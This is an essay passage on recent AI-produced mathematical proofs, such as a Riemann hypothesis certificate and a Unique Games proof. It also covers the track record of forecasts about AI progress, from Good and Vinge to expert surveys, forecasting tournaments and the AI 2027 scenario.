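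The philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. By that definition, the certificate Alpöge released is not a proof, but it is still an excellent reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis, and they can now drop that assumption without knowing why it is true. But they can't yet use the ideas in the certificate to solve other problems, which is a large part of what they wanted from a proof.

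### How far people understand the Riemann proof

Some of the difficulty came from how Alpöge released the proof. He first said a written version was more than 250,000 pages long and inappropriate to post, but later admitted the figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge expected most of those pages to be unnecessary.

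He could also say where the idea came from. He began with a simpler setting, in which polynomials replace whole numbers and mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis. He then looked for a way to adapt a method of Sergei Stepanov's from that setting to ordinary numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

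Readers had an outline of the proof within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components, which can be grouped into three stages. The first stage is a long argument that certain sums over primes can't rise much more than √x above their expected values throughout certain ranges of x. These ranges keep recurring, however large x becomes.

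The second stage uses the fact that a misplaced zero of the zeta function would make those sums swing too far. For example, a zero whose horizontal coordinate was 0.7 would cause swings of about x^0.7. When x is 10^20, that is ten thousand times as large as √x, so the first stage rules it out. The same reasoning rules out every zero to the right of the line at ½. The zeros are symmetric about that line, so none lies to the left either, and all of them lie on it.

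The second and third stages use well-understood methods that people can follow fairly easily. The first is much harder. It uses chains of about √x theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, and several other advanced tools from number theory.

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from an arithmetic bound on sums over primes, building on one mathematician's simplification and another's exposition. The paper does not derive the bound itself, which is the hard stage of the proof, so the short account people had by December 2 covered only the easier stages.

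*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the whole argument, including the hard estimate, in ordinary mathematical writing. On November 29, its author and the company AxiomMath independently extended the result to a wider family of functions. They used the same central strategy but handled the details differently, which is usually a good sign that people have understood an idea and aren't just copying it. The evidence is weaker here because AI systems helped to draft, reason through and check the written proof, so we can't tell from the text how much of the understanding is human.

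In March Tao thought that proving such a conjecture would probably take either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing fields. *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador's attempt to map which fields the proof draws on, reports that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. The proof may still contain a new connection, the other possibility Tao named.

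Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37. The comparison is reasonable as a description of how surprising the proof was, but less so of how well people understand it, since within about a hundred moves commentators could see what move 37 had done. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater on December 1 to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne explain the proof. Only two weeks after its release, the proof is therefore partly understood, and understanding is growing quickly.

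### More results than people can absorb

Most AI results get much less attention. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, and it withdrew three of them a day later. Li and colleagues note that the manuscripts formed 372 families of related results, and that many but not all came with formal proofs. The maintainers warned that some of those without formal proofs might contain problems. We can't use the 0.4% withdrawn to estimate how many are wrong, because nobody could have read more than a small part of the collection in a day.

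The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the approximate answers from the best standard method is as hard as some problems that computer scientists believe no computer can solve quickly. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for much of her career. Aaronson (2026) quotes her first reactions to the paper in his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. She said that it was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI, that it cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and that it spread one essential claim over many pages.

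The proof also uses a strange new recursive code, a way of spreading information over many symbols, which resembled neither of the codes she would have expected. She called it "some alien craziness". Among these cases, this is the clearest example of an AI system introducing an object that experts had not imagined. But she could already say what the code was for and how it differed from familiar ones, and she suspected that a more natural proof might exist. When she asked an AI model for the missing claim, it assembled the claim from different parts of the paper.

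So bad writing caused at least some of the trouble, and better writing can fix it. Experts managed to make sense of another AI result that autumn, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

The number of results may be a bigger problem than the difficulty of any one of them. If four specialists needed a month to understand and explain each of OpenAI's 372 families, the whole release would take 124 person-years of expert work. Mathematics has tens of thousands of researchers, so they could absorb one such release in a year or two if enough of them had the right training and put their own work aside. But the Riemann proof and the invariant subspace paper both arrived within the next two months. Aaronson wondered when, if ever, he and his colleagues would have time to digest it all.

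The Decoder reports that Tao has warned of "proof overload", with results arriving faster than people can review them. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao asked mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof. AI can help with this work too. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian example and confirm some of his calculations. Whether the gap keeps growing depends on whether AI improves as quickly at explaining as at proving, and on whether people want to spend time reading the explanations.

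### Surprising answers and open problems

Experts had expected several of these answers, but others surprised them, including one about how quickly two square tables of numbers can be multiplied. For tables with n rows and n columns, the work grows roughly as n^ω, and the method that students learn has ω equal to 3. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method with ω equal to about 2.81, and many computer scientists came to believe that the best possible value was 2. In November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled that colleagues had often expressed "extreme confidence" in 2. He had doubted it, but had no strong argument for any other value. He was even more surprised that anybody could prove 2 impossible.

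A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of a result that most experts did expect. It concerns two formulas for combining the entries of a square table, the permanent and the determinant. The permanent adds up certain products of entries, and the determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but the new theorem, VP ≠ VNP, shows that no method using only addition and multiplication can calculate permanents quickly.

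Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that computer scientists had long considered this problem a warm-up for P versus NP. The result is also weaker than it could be, because the two proofs show only that the number of steps needed to compute permanents must grow faster than any fixed power of n, while the best known method takes exponentially many.

P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture were still open in late November, according to a Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's September result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, shows that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Li and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether a flow can break down without one. Even the Jacobian conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

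In some fields, such as the search for elliptic curves of high rank, AI has mostly extended a human method. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation. All its fractional solutions can be built from a finite number of them, and the rank is the number of independent ones needed. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reports in "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" (November 2026). The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can be arbitrarily high.

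### What the proofs suggest about a superintelligence

These cases support the claim that a smarter agent's moves are unpredictable, since nobody foresaw the formulas for the Jacobian counterexample or the code in the Unique Games proof. But the solutions people find to open problems are equally unforeseen, because a problem stays open when nobody can see how to solve it.

Results were more predictable. Someone who knew in advance that an AI system would settle a conjecture could often have guessed the answer, though they would have been right about the Riemann hypothesis and wrong about Erdős's conjecture. Guessing is easier in mathematics because a conjecture has only two possible answers. But a system can also produce a result that people didn't ask for. In August, Anthropic reported that a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis had produced a different result as a byproduct.

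The evidence so far counts against the claim that superhuman work must be incomprehensible. People have explained much of what they studied closely, usually with concepts they already had, as those who believe that human understanding is universal would expect. The cases do support the milder worry that explanations may come too late, since people have not yet studied most of the October results closely.

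However, people posed every one of these problems, so they know what the answers are about, even if they may not understand the answers themselves. For the same reason, these cases hardly test whether a superintelligence would do something unimaginable. Mathematicians had imagined the Riemann hypothesis 167 years before the proof. A system that chose its own questions might develop a subject whose purpose nobody could see, but so far there has been little opportunity to observe this.

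Accepting a result without understanding it is also unusually safe in mathematics, because a program can check the proof mechanically. Most fields have no similar check. If a superintelligence proposed a new banking system, no program could certify that it would prevent a crisis, so people would have to understand the proposal, trust it or reject it.

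## How well people have forecast AI so far

Past forecasts of AI are relevant to Vinge's wall, even though the wall concerns minds greater than ours, because it would be odd if foresight worked well until such a mind arrived and then failed completely. There is less reason to expect a wall just beyond human ability if people foresaw AI's progress toward it, but prediction may already be failing if they have been badly wrong. The long record of forecasts is mostly about results, such as when AI would reach some level of ability, how it would score on a test and how much it would change the economy.

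### The dates that Good and Vinge gave

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was at least a quarter of a century too early. When the century ended, a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no machine came close to outdoing people at every intellectual activity. A forecaster who says "more probable than not" may expect to be wrong almost half the time, so we can learn little about Good's judgment from one miss.

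Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, which was not a superhuman intellect. But because AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for decades, Vinge had added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

He based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop he described expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a brain does 10²⁴ calculations by adulthood. That is roughly 10¹⁵ a second, which a single Nvidia chip has been able to do since 2022. On that estimate, the majority was right. A minority thought the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak, in which case today's computers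 still fall short of the brain.

Vinge said much less about how anyone would write the software. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that in 1983 he had called the Singularity more certain than the technical processes that would lead to it. He thought nobody could yet predict those processes and that this was "not important".

### What AI researchers expected

Forecasts in early polls were fairly cautious, although AI researchers have a reputation for promising too much. In 1972 the AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Hardly anyone chose ten years or less, 17% chose twenty, and the largest group, a quarter, chose more than fifty. At a 2006 conference on the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41% of those who voted said machines would need more than fifty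 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said machines never would.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom report both polls along with their own from 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people and received 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted, so Fisher and Severini reasonably suspect the sample favored people who already took the idea seriously. But the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave a median of 2050, only ten years later.

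Müller and Bostrom also asked which kinds of research would contribute most, and let people choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%, though these three together produced today's language models. Fewer than half of the respondents chose each of these main ingredients, but their date may still turn out to be about right. People can evidently be more sure of a result than of how it will be reached, even when they are predicting other people.

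The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, asking when machines will be able to do every task better than people, without help. According to its *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), the combined forecast for a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey (2060 in the final analysis). In October 2023, after ChatGPT's release, 2,778 researchers answered almost the same questions for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Their combined forecast was 2047, thirteen years earlier than the final figure from the survey just over a year before.

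These dates also depend on the wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for every task. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do their jobs, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts acknowledges that small differences in framing change the answers and says it keeps all the versions for this reason.

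Predictions of human-level AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead no matter when they are made, which Müller and Bostrom mention as another reason for suspicion. The median in their own survey was about 27 years ahead, and the AI Impacts date of 2047 was 24 years ahead. The 2016 and 2022 surveys don't fit this pattern, since their dates were about 45 and 37 years ahead.

Nobody can check most of these answers yet, because no machine can do every task better than people. Forecasts about mathematics are an exception. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives their median answer as about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI released a result on the Navier-Stokes equations that, in Todd's view, seems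 to have solved one of these problems.

The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its panel of experts in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI will solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the most confident quarter put the chance at 81% or more and the least confident quarter at 30% or less.

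### Tournaments with scored answers

A tournament tests forecasters more fairly than a survey, because the organizers settle in advance how they will judge each question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts 172 questions about threats to humanity. Of these questions, 38 now have answers, and four of those 38 are about how well AI would perform by a given date. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

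| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. A forecaster who had given this a 2.3% chance would get a Brier score of 1.91, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

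The forecasters were not cautious about technology in general. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 by a factor of 30 to 60, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Individual forecasters did no better overall than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

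Later forecasts of test scores were also too low. In November and December 2025 the institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the hardest set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts' error was therefore smaller than the timing suggests.

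The same thing happened with forecasts of METR's time horizon in spring 2026. The panel predicted the length of the longest software tasks that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters said 3.5. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on May 8, three days before the survey ended.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, checked his own forecasts too. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

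Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a model scores 2% and its score doubles every six months, it will reach 4% after six months and 32% after two years. Someone who sees only the first rise and expects another two points every six months will predict 10%. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he corrected both mistakes.

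The tendency to forecast too low is some evidence against the idea that prediction is already failing, because forecasters can correct for it by aiming higher, whereas they couldn't do much about random errors. The examples from 2025 and 2026 can't establish that forecasts are getting worse as AI becomes more capable, because they come from different tests and cover different lengths of time.

### Who expected too much

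Some well-known people made the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions, five of which it had settled by September. One came true, the Olympiad gold. The other four did not:

- Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
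- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The site chooses the most prominent predictions, and people rarely become famous for moderate ones, so its record is weak evidence about forecasters in general. But three of the four misses are about AI taking over people's work, which takes longer than passing a test because employers have to trust the systems and reorganize around them. Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

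Forecasts of economic effects have had mixed results. Most forecasters expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. They deserve only modest credit for this, because it is easy to predict that little will change in a year or two. But they underestimated how much people would pay for AI. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had passed $100 billion by July. They might be equally slow to foresee a large effect on employment.

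### Forecasts that moved during 2026

The panel's latest forecasts of human-level AI date from April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on almost all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050, and superforecasters expected 2047. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also compares expectations of AI's impact on society by 2040 with those of nine months earlier. On a scale where 8 is a technology as important as electricity and 10 is one as important as the rise of humans, the experts' average rose from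 7.86 to 8.06.

Other forecasters changed their minds much more. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-writer, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had found no good scenarios that followed events all the way through. They chose 2027 because Kokotajlo considered it the single most likely year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median was already 2028, meaning he thought an intelligence explosion was as likely as not by that year, and other members of the group expected it later.

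AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In August 2026, the forecast dates moved slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

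Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected such a system in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The panel's median date for something similar was more than twenty years later, but the panel had answered before the autumn's results.

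The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The chance of that was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. Either the estimate or the model could be wrong. If METR were five times as likely to publish such an estimate when the speed-up was real as when it wasn't, someone who had given the speed-up a 4% chance should raise that to only about 17%. Lifland and colleagues evidently trusted METR more than their own model, with good reason, since the model contained many guesses, but METR's estimate was also very uncertain.

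They also tried several simpler methods, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. These don't provide much independent support, because several extend Anthropic's own recent figures. Todd cites the group's estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. That makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts of the period, though many people found it extreme in 2025. Its hardest test is still ahead, because most of the dramatic events it describes are yet to come.

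### Do forecasts make a future seem inevitable?

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, think that arguments about AI's long-term future depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history. Expert surveys can hide this. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments in 2014 and relied on surveys instead, but Fisher and Severini suggest that he may have reintroduced the same ideas, because many of the researchers who replied had absorbed them.

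Both people who predict a singularity and their critics have relied too much on extrapolating curves. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had begun by extrapolating the growth of coal production, concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. That date, a year before von Foerster's, has passed. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, believes that growth always levels off. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

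Critics' most serious objection to AGI forecasts is that they could help bring AGI about. If companies and governments believe that somebody will soon build it, each has a reason to get there before its rivals, so AGI might arrive largely because enough powerful people thought it inevitable. Vinge made part of this argument in 1993, when he wrote that progress would continue even if every government feared the result, because anyone who held back would lose to a competitor.

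The AI Futures Project replies, in effect, that it publishes dates so that people can change them. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. More than half of the researchers in a recent survey also favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

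This answers the charge that the forecasters consider the future inevitable, but not the worry about how others will use their work. An executive who reads that a superhuman AI researcher may arrive in 2027 can ignore the call for a pause and order more chips. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Even if forecasts speed up AI development, that would not make them less accurate, since a prediction can come true because people believed it.

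In 2022, people disagreed fiercely about whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the answer is now known. Fisher and Severini therefore go too far when they write that such disagreements may never be fully answerable. Their caution applies better to forecasts that extend decades ahead.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Researchers have also predicted what would follow human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median chance of 10% that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of matching them, and 75% within thirty years. The groups surveyed differed more on this question than on the date of human-level AI. People from the conferences on general AI gave a 90% chance within thirty years, while the most-cited researchers gave 50%.

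AI Impacts has asked experts about an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does nearly all research, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2023, slightly more than half of those who answered gave this argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, found continued disagreement over whether such an explosion is possible and when it might come.

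In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks, so their records so far are little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust. The next group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

Every AI forecast scored so far has been about systems that people built and could test. The organizers could define the outcomes in advance, such as winning a gold medal. No forecast of what a superintelligence would do has yet been shown to be right or wrong, and a forecaster who predicted AI's test scores perfectly might still have no idea what it would attempt once it could pass every test.
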